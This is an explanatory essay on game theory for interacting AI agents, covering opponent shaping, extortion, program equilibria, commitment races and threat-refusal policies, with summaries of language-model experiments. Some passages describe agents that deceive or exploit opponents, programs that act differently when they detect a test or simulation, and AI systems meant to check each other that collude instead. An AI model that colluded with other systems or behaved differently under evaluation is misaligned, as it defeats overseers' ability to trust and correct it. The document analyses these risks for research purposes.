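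Researchers call this opponent shaping. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). Let a and b stand for Alice's and Bob's strategies, and V(a, b) for Alice's score. An ordinary learner changes a to increase V(a, b). Under LOLA, Alice first predicts the change Δb that Bob will make to improve his own score, then changes a to increase V(a, b + Δb). Since Δb depends on a, she can choose her strategy partly for its effect on what Bob learns next.

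To make that prediction, Alice needs to know how Bob learns. If he uses LOLA too, her assumption that he is a simple learner is wrong. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, doesn't need the prediction. It treats Bob's whole course of learning as one long game and learns how to play it by trial and error. But one side then has to learn slowly while the other learns fast, much like the hosts and symbionts.

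A learner can also resist extortion with the "unbending" strategies described in *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023). An extortioner who faces one of these strategies and wants the highest score eventually offers an equal split. Tit-for-tat is a rough illustration. If Bob plays it, Alice scores 1 with any extortion factor above 1, but 3 if she plays tit-for-tat too. If Bob keeps to it and Alice is the one who learns, she has a reason to give up extortion. Until she does, Bob gets 1 instead of the 1.91 he could have had by giving in.

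### When both agents shape each other

Two fixed extortioners earn only 1 each, but two extortioners that can still learn push each other toward cooperation, because the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2025. They argued that agents should train against both naive learners and agents that shape others. Training against naive learners gives agents a reason to try extortion instead of always defecting, and training against other shapers turns that extortion into cooperation.

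Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that this can happen without separate groups of fast and slow learners. Their agents were small neural networks that could adapt to an opponent during a single game of 100 rounds. They did this through in-context learning, which means that a network responds to what it has seen so far without any change to its learned numbers. Training changed those numbers only between games, so each agent learned quickly within a game and slowly across games.

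The agents played half of their games against each other and half against opponents with randomly chosen strategies based on the last round. They had to work out from the play which kind of opponent they faced. In ten runs with different random starting points, they came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then separated the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the random opponents. It learned to identify each opponent's strategy during the game and switch to the best reply.
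2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share by exploiting its readiness to adapt.
3. They let two of these extortioners train against each other. Each made the other more cooperative, first within single games and then in what they learned across games.

Cooperation disappeared when Weis and colleagues either told the agents at the start who their opponent was or removed the random opponents. In both cases the agents no longer needed to adapt during a game, so they could not be extorted in this way, and they ended up always defecting. Being open to extortion was therefore part of what made these agents cooperate. This suggests that training an agent to resist every attempt to influence it could reduce cooperation, as could labelling agents so that others recognise them immediately.

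The results were less stable with a second, standard training method called advantage actor-critic. In the second step, its extortioner earned about 1.25 a round, compared with about 0.9 for the first method's extortioner and 1 for mutual cooperation. In the third step, pairs trained with the standard method moved toward cooperation at first, but some later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to large AI models, which also learn in context and train on varied tasks. But they tested only small networks in one simple game, and the first method began by training its networks on 200,000 games between random opponents.

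### Language models in repeated dilemmas

There is some direct evidence that large language models can shape each other's learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which describes itself as the first study of the question, paired language-model agents in repeated games and made one agent in each pair a shaper, which tried to influence what the other learned. Shapers exploited their opponents in competitive games and guided them to outcomes that benefited both in cooperative ones. An agent that learns from its dealings with others could therefore be a target for extortion without ever receiving a demand.

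Other experiments with language models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma provide less evidence about extortion. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a tournament in which models played against classical strategies such as those above, with 20 games for each pair. The models won more often and by larger margins as the number of rounds grew. They may have been adapting to their opponents, and extortioners exploit players that adapt. But beating an opponent does not show that a model scored well, since an extortioner that drives everyone to defect never loses either, yet scores poorly. The wording of the instructions also strongly affected how the models played.

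*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different providers and generations differ in how they cooperate, even as their play in competitive games becomes more alike. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, the instructions to each model specified exactly ten rounds. This is a poor setting for extortion because Alice cannot reward or punish what Bob does in the last round, and he would have little time to learn her terms. The students in Wang and colleagues' experiment gave in to extortion only when they had 500 rounds to learn, so a fair test of language models would probably need much longer games with no announced end.

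## Agents that can read each other's programs

Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation because a player can always answer a defection in a later round. Programs can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, because a program can read another's code and respond to it before either moves.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, turned this idea into what is called a program game. Alice and Bob each submit a program, which receives the text of the other's program and then makes a move in the original game, such as cooperating or defecting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Every program has to produce a move eventually, so *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests treating a program that runs forever as if it had defected.

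Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1. The same is true for Alice, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if Alice's program always defects, Bob can do no better than defect.

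This argument does not depend on the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory about how to play against a copy, because Bob's choice of program causes Alice's program to act differently. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), McAfee described the same program in 1984 and Howard in 1988, both before Tennenholtz's article.

### Cooperation without identical text

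Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical text is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if Bob adds a comment to his copy of the program, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Agents built for different owners will differ by much more than a comment. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds that would both gain if each gave its last $10,000 to climate work instead of cleaning its own town's streets. If AI systems manage the funds, each system may contain code about its own town, so the texts would never match.

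An alternative is for programs to cooperate on the basis of proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, since each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that they are not. It applies to any formal system that can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". Such a system can also prove P itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies the theorem to FairBot, in steps like these:

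1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system can prove this from FairBot's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

FairBot cannot be exploited as long as the formal system proves only true statements, because it never cooperates without proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It can also cooperate with programs whose code is completely different from its own.

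A real program cannot search forever, but Löb's theorem also has a version for programs with limited resources. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied a FairBot-like program that runs a limited search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. They matched this cautious program against a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and any proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since the cautious program cannot be exploited, it defects and the trusting program cooperates. With Alice and Bob's payoffs, the cautious program's owner would get 5 and the other owner nothing.

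Even a limited search for proofs would take far too long to run in practice, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out mathematically what the programs would do. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler approach that uses simulation. The program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 1 percent. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and makes the same move.

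When two of these programs meet, Alice's runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 1 percent chance of cooperating without running another, so the chain ends after 100 programs on average. The last program cooperates, and all the earlier ones copy it. Without that 1 percent chance, the chain would never end. If Bob submits a program that always defects, he gets 5 one time in a hundred and 1 the rest of the time, or 1.04 on average, so he does better by cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs of this kind respond the same way to any two programs that act the same, even if their text differs.

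### Lopsided agreements

Program games have many other equilibria, and some of them are very unequal. Tennenholtz proved that any outcome the players' strategies can produce is a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least their threat point, which is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to, however well the player responds. Results about how wide a range of outcomes can be equilibria are usually called folk theorems. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, Bob's threat point is 1, because he can always get at least 1 by defecting and Alice can keep him from getting more by defecting too.

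The proof uses a longer version of the program that compares texts. This version assigns each player a move and includes a punishment for anyone who submits a different program. Suppose it assigns Bob to cooperate and Alice to cooperate with a probability of 40 percent. Alice then gets 4.2 on average and Bob gets 1.2. If Bob submits a different program, Alice's defects and he gets at most 1, so he accepts the unequal terms. As Alice's assigned probability of cooperating falls toward one third, her payoff approaches 4.33 and his approaches 1. Payoffs under extortion in the repeated game approach the same limits as the extortion factor grows.

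Alice can make this threat credible without a bad temper or a reputation for carrying out threats, because Bob's program can read the punishment in her code and the rules of the game do not let her change the code afterwards.

### The button again

Suppose Bob's program decides how much to pay, and Alice's decides whether to press the button. Alice can be sure of keeping $10,000 by not pressing, while Bob cannot be sure of keeping anything. The folk theorem therefore allows any payment from nothing to Bob's entire $10,000, whereas Nash's bargaining model gave a single payment of $4,750.

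Even if Alice will demand either $1,000 or nothing, letting the agents read each other's code does not determine the outcome. This table lists Alice's final wealth first.

| | Bob's program pays if Alice's would otherwise press | Bob's program never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's program presses unless Bob pays | $11,000, $9,000 | $9,500, $0 |
| Alice's program never presses | $10,000, $10,000 | $10,000, $10,000 |

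As with the choice of whether to rig the button, there are two equilibria. In one, Alice's program threatens and Bob's pays. In the other, Bob's program never pays and Alice's never presses the button. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious way to choose between them, even when the agents can simulate each other perfectly. If both players submit the uncompromising program, Alice's program presses the button. Both programs can predict this, but neither contains an instruction to avoid it.

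More flexible programs can fail in the same way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their owners, Alice and Bob. The first time slot is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, the second is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and the third is worth 1 to each. They get nothing if they don't meet. Each owner expects the other's program to insist on its owner's favourite slot unless it faces a program that never budges. The best response is to submit a program that never budges, but if both owners do this, there is no meeting. The assistants read each other's code correctly, but each owner guessed wrongly what the other would submit. A program that could renegotiate might have saved the meeting.

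### When it helps to be readable

The better predictor can be at a disadvantage. Suppose Alice can predict exactly what Bob will do, but he cannot inspect her. If he has a firm policy of never paying, she can see this and has no reason to threaten him. She could still bind herself to press the button, but he would not see that she had done so, and it would not change his decision.

Suppose instead that Bob can read Alice, but she cannot read him. She binds herself to press the button unless he pays, and he sees this and pays. In both cases, the readable party gains because the other can verify its commitment and adapt to it. Baumann compares this to the advantage of moving first. People might have this advantage over an AI system that could predict them but they could not understand.

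However, being predictable helps Bob only if he will refuse to pay. If Alice can see that he would panic and pay, she has a reason to threaten him. Most people probably cannot commit themselves firmly enough to benefit from being predictable to a machine.

The party that can read the other's program may therefore do better not to read it. Bob could submit a program that never reads Alice's code. If Alice can confirm this, she knows that binding herself will not influence him. But Bob's program then cannot distinguish a FairBot from a program that always defects, so he gives up the cooperative equilibria.

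Another option is to read the code but ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible. Baumann suggests that an agent using an updateless decision theory might do this. Such an agent roughly follows the policy that would have seemed best before it learned anything about its situation. Bob could then still cooperate with a FairBot, but his program would need to distinguish threats from ordinary offers, which requires setting the default.

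### Revealing secrets on conditions

Readable programs might also prevent fights that result from private information. In the earlier example, B could not tell whether A was weak or strong and offered it half of the prize. A strong A fought instead, because fighting was worth 0.7 to it. If B could have inspected A's army, it would have offered a strong A 0.7.

In the model of war in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), inspectors sent to A would also learn which of two places is its weak point. B would not risk a sneak attack without knowing this, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. If A would lose 0.1 from a successful attack, a strong A would end up with 0.6 after an inspection and a settlement, so it refuses the inspection and fights.

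DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a program that reveals its owner's secrets only after checking that the other program will do the same and carry out a particular settlement, which here would include leaving the weak point alone. If the other program fails the check, the first reveals nothing and punishes the other side. The settlement might avoid war by giving a strong A 0.72 and a weak A 0.52. Both sides would then do better than if B offered half and sometimes had to fight, with B's average rising from 0.4 to 0.43.

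They proved a folk theorem for such programs. Any outcome that would be possible if everyone's secrets were known can be an equilibrium, as long as each player's expected payoff is at least the lowest the others could hold it to. The possible equilibria include efficient outcomes, where no player could do better without making another worse off, but also lopsided ones, so the players still have to agree on which settlement to aim for.

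The theorem makes strong assumptions. It requires that players can verify each other's commitments and cannot fake the information they reveal. They must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible secret is, and have access to a random signal that they all trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the result as an idealized standard that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions can meet.

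They also designed a program that comes close to this standard by simulating the others, as Oesterheld's does. If the simulation has a 1 percent chance of stopping at each step, a player who submits a different program can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game. The design gives no program information about how deep in the chain of simulations it is running, because a program that could detect it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

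An agent that shows its code to another may give away secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's code in full but report only what actions the programs would take and what information they would reveal. If a copy tried to send out anything more, the box would delete everything inside.

### Neural networks as programs

Most of this theory assumes that reading a program reveals what it will do, which is not true of a large neural network. Checking whether two networks are identical is easy, so copies of one model could use Tennenholtz's program. But any further training of one copy would change its learned numbers and break the match, even if it still behaved the same way in the game.

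Simulation looks more promising than proof, because Bob can run a copy of Alice's network without understanding how it works. DiGiovanni and Clifton think neural networks could make the decisions in the program they propose, but they warn that networks trained separately may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing a model's source code may be impractical.

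Suppose each player can always switch to a program that makes a different move but looks the same to the other player. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, if the players do not choose their programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect. In the button game, Bob doesn't pay and Alice doesn't press, because he cannot tell a program that would press from one that wouldn't. Poor inspection therefore prevents both cooperation and extortion through code. Testing the programs can deter defection only if the programs cannot distinguish a test from the real interaction.

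They also simulated cases between full transparency and none, using eight simple programs that received only partial information about their opponents. When the programs had more information, equilibria could sustain more cooperation, and populations in which successful programs spread also became more cooperative. The exceptions were narrow ranges of low transparency. Duclaux and colleagues see this cooperation as a possible danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work might collude instead. In that case, people may want to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

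### Language models that write and read programs

A language model could avoid some of these difficulties by writing a short program to play on its behalf. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models can read and write such programs.

The reading test used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public software library. A model had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names and comments were removed, and 84 percent of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Models had more trouble with strategies that involved chance.

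These results show that models can follow the logic of a program without relying on its labels. But 88 percent is below the 90 percent that a trader risking $10,000 to gain $1,000 would want. Newer models probably read code better, but an opponent could write deliberately misleading code, which programmers writing a public library have little reason to do.

For the writing test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for two games. One was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, players moved around a grid collecting coins, and a player lost two points when the opponent took a coin of that player's colour. The agents rewrote their programs over ten stages, after seeing their opponent's previous code and the results so far. Some agents had instructions only to maximize their score, others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and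 a third group could use deception where it helped.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not score much better than those opponents. Agents of all three kinds generally scored highest against the cooperative ones, which lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. In a model where successful types spread, the agents that simply maximized their score took over the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established.

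The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. The agents still responded to earlier programs they had seen when they rewrote their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they moved toward simple variants of tit-for-tat, which need only the history of play. Because each game had ten rounds, the programs could cooperate without reading code during play, so the experiment does not show whether language models would find a cooperative program equilibrium in a single round. Neither game included anything like Alice's button.

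Language models may also make it easier to prove how programs will behave. Over about two months, agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of formal proof in Duclaux and colleagues' work. A separate proof checker verified every result, so nobody had to trust the models that wrote the proofs. The outcomes of some pairings of very short programs are still unknown because they depend on an open problem about how long certain proofs must be.

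## Committing first and refusing to give in

In a program game, both players submit their programs at the same time. Real agents can choose when to commit, and the first to commit may force the other to adapt. In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before the other does, so both may lock in incompatible demands.

### How a race goes wrong

Suppose agents A and B must divide a prize worth 100. Each can hand control to a successor that will demand 60 and fight if it gets less, and a fight destroys the prize. If A does this and B finds out in time, B does best to accept 40. But B needs an hour to inspect A's successor and confirm that it will never back down. If A hands over control at noon and B, still unsure, does the same at half past twelve, both successors insist on 60 and neither agent gets anything. Faster inspection would shorten the period in which this can happen,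 but each agent would still want to commit first.

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that this can happen to any agents that judge actions purely by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it worries enough about its reputation. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. Two of them in conflict will each want to commit first.

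Whether an agent counts as committing first depends on how much it knew about its rival when it committed, rather than on clock time. If B hands over to a successor in March without having heard of A, that successor will be just as stubborn as one built in January. If B first works out what A will probably demand, it may adapt to that demand before A makes it. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully, even though both would gain if both waited.

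Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent may make a disastrous commitment, because the pressure to be early makes agents commit while they are less wise than they will later become. AI systems may also be more prone than people to ruinous fights over threats, which are rare among people, because they may be able to bind themselves more easily and some may be too powerful to retaliate against. Kokotajlo gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It was fortunate that she could not bind herself to carry out the threat. His claims were tentative, and he was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem.

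### A demand game

A simple game gives some idea of how often such agents would fight. Each agent demands either 60 or 40 without knowing the other's demand. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 equally. A's payoff comes first.

| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| A demands 40 | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

In two of the equilibria, one agent demands 60 and the other 40. In the third, both choose at random. Let p be the chance that the other agent demands 60. Demanding 60 brings 60(1 − p) on average, and demanding 40 brings 40p + 50(1 − p). These are equal when p is 1/5, so each agent demands 60 one time in five, and they fight 4 percent of the time. Each gets 48 on average, only 2 less than an even split would give.

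The result is much worse if the agents can make larger demands. In each row below, each agent can demand either the amount shown or the amount that would be left over.

| Larger demand | Chance that each agent makes it | Chance of a fight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

An agent that yields to a demand for 90 gets only 10, so it has little to lose by risking a fight.

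The 4 percent figure also holds only if each agent correctly estimates how likely the other is to demand 60, and a modest error can make conflict certain or rule it out. Suppose both put the chance at 10 percent. Each then expects 54 from demanding 60 and 49 from demanding 40, so both demand 60 and fight. If both put it at 30 percent, each expects 42 from demanding 60 and 47 from demanding 40, so both demand 40 and don't fight.

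Agents that played this game every day would notice they were fighting more often than expected and could correct their beliefs. An agent that binds itself once, for a single large dispute, gets no such chance. If it also committed early to avoid learning about its rival, its beliefs about that rival may be little better than guesses.

### Before and after the programs are known

DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, drops the assumption that agents choose their programs simultaneously. He divides a dispute into two phases, separated by time T, the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to. After T, each program reports its demand and what it will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the prize accordingly. Otherwise, each carries out its stated response, such as starting a fight or walking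 away.

Before T, an agent can commit, prepare (for example, by thinking for longer or developing a better way to make commitments), or control what it learns about the other agent's commitments. A commitment can be partial. For example, A might rule out accepting less than 50 but leave everything else open until it knows more. It could also hand its remaining decisions to a successor, or bind itself to follow a particular decision theory. Partial commitments let an agent act early without fixing every detail, but if two agents each rule out accepting less than 60, they have already made a peaceful division impossible.

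An agent controls what it learns by opening or closing an information channel, such as a server that both sides trust to report commitments. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove that it will. B might lock in a high demand first, hoping that A will see it and adapt. A can remove this incentive by visibly closing its channel until it is ready to commit. This is risky because B might close its own channel for the same reason, and both would then choose blindly, as in the demand game.

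The model assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. It covers only two agents, so it ignores reputation, and it leaves out the choices of the agents' developers. DiGiovanni considers these substantial simplifications, but he does not assume that the agents have fixed abilities, maximize expected payoffs, or will reach a Nash equilibrium.

### Why the agents may not reach an equilibrium

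DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo “equilibrium”* that an advanced agent can have a reason not to read another agent's program before choosing its own. Being able to read each other's programs therefore may not lead agents to a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose B can read A's program before choosing its own. A knows that an agent that looks first probably means to adapt, so A may write its program to demand 60 if B has looked and 40 otherwise. B would then get 40 by looking. If B demanded 40 without looking, it would get 50, and it would get at least 40 even if it were wrong about A's program. B would do better still by demanding 60 without looking, provided A's program does what B expects. If A's program cannot tell whether B has looked, A can watch the server and, as soon as B uses it, lock in a high demand.

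B could instead write a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands conflict. But A then has a reason to demand more from any such program. In both cases, B avoids a fight by being willing to adapt, and A can exploit that willingness.

DiGiovanni considers several reasons to expect an equilibrium anyway. One is that rational agents should have accurate beliefs about each other, since they can study each other's past behaviour. He replies that A can't infer enough from B's past behaviour. B's choices in earlier disputes depended on what it then believed about other agents, and it may have changed its mind since. Those disputes may also have had lower stakes, or a court to settle them. It is unclear how A should extrapolate from them to a single dispute with enormous stakes.

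Another reason is that rational agents might reason alike, so each could predict the other by looking at itself. DiGiovanni thinks agents would more likely fall into several clusters, each able to predict only its own members. Two agents could follow the same decision theory and still describe the problem differently or notice different evidence. People also often depart from equilibrium even in games far simpler than these, which weakens the claim that it is a good prediction in practice.

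DiGiovanni recommends asking what each agent would plausibly believe about the other, and what it would do given those beliefs. This is sensible, but it removes the 4 percent estimate without replacing it. It also doesn't imply that fights will be common. In an earlier essay, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he said he expected smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he objected to how confidently others ruled it out. Fair demands are safer because more agents will accept them.

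### Never giving in

A target can also commit early by adopting a policy of never giving in to threats. Bob's policy deters Alice if she knows that he will never pay. He faces a difficult decision if she threatens him anyway and he is certain that she will carry out the threat.

Under **causal decision theory**, Bob should pay, because refusing cannot undo a threat that Alice has already made. But before any threat, he may have reason under the same theory to bind himself to refuse, if potential threateners will see this. His commitment would then cause them to leave him alone.

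Under **evidential decision theory**, he should usually pay too. He has already received the threat, so refusing is no longer evidence that he won't receive one. He might still refuse if he thinks many other agents reason as he does. His refusal would then be evidence that they refuse too, and that threats against people like him will become rarer.

Under **updateless decision theory**, Bob follows the policy that looked best before he knew about the threat. Suppose everyone who can threaten him will do so if his policy is to pay. If his policy is to refuse, the only people who still threaten him are the fraction f who carry out their threats whatever his policy is. For each person who can threaten him, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs an average of $10,000 × f. He should therefore refuse if f is below 1/10, which equals his critical risk. If he adopts that policy, he will refuse even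 when he can see that Alice is one of the people who will carry out their threats anyway.

Many people find this last result hard to accept. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made this objection in 2018 to functional decision theory, a related theory proposed by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his example, a blackmailer can ruin you by revealing an indiscretion but will keep quiet if you pay him $1 once. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, whereas functional decision theory says you should refuse. Its defenders reply that people who are known to refuse rarely receive such demands. That is a good reason to become someone who refuses, but it is less help to someone who has already refused and been ruined.

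Schwarz's case is also unusually unfavorable to refusing, because the demand is only a dollar. If ruin would cost $100,000, refusing is the better policy only if fewer than one blackmailer in 100,000 would go ahead regardless of the target's policy. So unless blackmailers predict their targets almost perfectly, an updateless agent should pay the dollar too. Refusal is much easier to defend when demands are larger and threateners are more careful.

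The choice of decision theory may therefore matter less than whether the threatener responds to the target's policy. DiGiovanni points out that a causal agent can get much the same protection by committing in advance. He sees no clear reason to expect agents following the other theories to end up with more resources. The theories still disagree about what to do when nobody could have seen a commitment. If two updateless agents both ignore what they learn about each other's demands, they again face a game of Chicken.

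### Threateners that have already committed

A policy of refusing protects Bob only if Alice takes it into account before she commits herself. If she has already rigged the button, it fires when he refuses. Alice hasn't exploited him, since she is $500 poorer, but he has still lost everything.

A defender of refusal can answer that if enough people refuse, committing to threats without checking the targets' policies loses money. Alice profits only if more than a third of her targets pay. Each refuser therefore helps to protect the others, although the refusers Alice threatens bear the loss. She would do better to check each target's policy first and threaten only those who would pay.

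But the same argument can work for the threatener. If Alice expects targets to give in to anyone who cannot back down, she has a reason to commit to her threat without first checking how the target will respond. This benefits her only if some targets would refuse a threatener who might back down but give in to one who can't. Bob can remove that benefit by also refusing threateners who are already committed, but he then has to accept the loss whenever he meets one. How well his policy works depends on how many such threateners exist, which nobody knows for AI agents.

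### Refusing some of the time

A target can discourage excessive demands without refusing all of them. Suppose B thinks 50 is a fair share of the prize for A, and A demands 60. If B accepts with a probability just under 5/6, A gets slightly less than 50 on average, so A would have done better to ask for 50. In general, B should accept a demand for any amount d above 50 with a probability just under 50/d.

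| A demands | B accepts with probability just under | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5/6 | just under 50 | about 33 |
| 80 | 5/8 | just under 50 | about 12.5 |
| 90 | 5/9 | just under 50 | about 5.6 |

B would get nothing by refusing all of these demands. It would get more by always accepting, but it could then expect A to demand nearly everything.

Bob can do the same with the button. If he pays with a probability just under 1/3, threatening him is slightly unprofitable for Alice. If she has already committed to the threat, the button still fires about two times out of three, and he loses about $7,000 on average, compared with $10,000 if he always refused.

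DiGiovanni calls this approach the Fair Policy and doubts that it solves the problem. It works if nearly every agent adopts it, or if the other agent chooses the best reply to it. But A might have committed to 60 without considering B's policy, for the same reason that B avoids considering A's. A and B would then fight at least one time in six.

### Making disagreement less costly

Agents can also replace the fight with something less destructive. DiGiovanni discusses a proposal by Yudkowsky in which agents that disagree make a series of concessions. Each agent starts with the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each side. It then offers outcomes that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, such as 98 and 99, then 96 and 98. The two eventually meet at a deal that wastes some value but is still better than fighting. Because every concession also leaves the other agent worse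 off, neither gains by exaggerating what it considers fair.

A commenter on DiGiovanni's model suggested punishing in proportion to how far the demands overlap. Each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond what the first agent's demand leaves over. It also destroys another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51, each ends up with 47. If both demand 60, each ends up with 20, which is much better than nothing.

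Milder punishment also makes large demands more tempting. If two demands of 60 leave each agent with 20 instead of destroying the whole prize, each agent in the random equilibrium demands 60 one time in three, and their demands clash 11 percent of the time instead of 4 percent. Each agent's average payoff falls from 48 to about 46.7. Milder punishment still limits the loss from mistaken beliefs, since two agents that wrongly expect each other to yield would get 20 each instead of nothing.

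An agent may also refuse to join such a scheme. If A is confident that B would back down from a real fight, A may fear that B will demand more once a fight is impossible. B could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the scheme, which is hard.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post, shows how easily such proposals can fail. It originally relied on the idea that agents could resist each other's influence by not simulating one another until they had committed. A few days later, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim to say only that the proposed solution would keep a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster.

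### When both sides think they are being fair

Agents that want only a fair share can also end up fighting. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 hours of computing time. A could use all of it, but B could use only 50 hours. Nash's bargaining solution gives each 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets about 67 hours and B about 33. If A insists on its share under Kalai–Smorodinsky and B on its share under Nash, their demands add up to about 117 hours.

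Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems, each using a different one of these rules, that commit early to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war. Partial refusal would make war less likely but not prevent it. B thinks that A deserves 50 hours, so it would accept a demand for 67 with a probability just under 3/4. They would fight about a quarter of the time, although neither was trying to exploit the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on safe Pareto improvements partly because these do not require agents to agree on what is fair.

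Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested how this problem affects agents that learn. In one of their games, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and both get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach gives the larger total, Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, and tossing a coin maximizes the product of their average payoffs (3 and 1.5). Each option follows from a reasonable principle, and the players have no neutral way to choose between the principles.

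The problem disappears if the payoffs are 3 and 2 for one concert and 2 and 3 for the other. Tossing a coin then gives each player 2.5 on average, and it is the recommended choice under every principle that treats the players alike.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them, as might happen if two companies built negotiating systems without consulting each other. Some agents used the opponent-shaping method LOLA. Others used a more elaborate form of tit-for-tat, which learns to cooperate according to a chosen principle and punishes departures from it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game, the agents usually cooperated. In the concert game and a lopsided version of the coin game, they did slightly worse if they followed the same principle and much worse if they followed different ones. In the lopsided coin game, some agents mistook a partner's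 attempt to be fair for defection and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable principles. When an agent saw its partner following a different principle, it picked again at random from its own set. It punished only real defection. This greatly improved cooperation, and pairs failed to coordinate only when their sets had no principle in common.

But flexible agents were easy to exploit, because an agent willing to follow either principle ended up following whichever one a stubborn partner insisted on. In the concert game, a flexible first player would get 2 instead of 4 if its partner accepted only Stravinsky. Owners who expect this have a reason to build stubborn agents, and two stubborn agents with different principles get nothing.

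The agents in these experiments were simple by current standards, and they knew each other's payoffs exactly. Language-model agents can discuss which principle to use, and this might help them find one they both accept. But they may also have to guess each other's payoffs, which brings back the problem of private information.

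## What language-model agents do in conflicts

Unlike the agents that Stastny and colleagues trained, language-model agents can tell one another their goals. This should prevent conflicts that start from a misunderstanding, as long as the agents check each other's goals before they attack.

### Three agents on one server

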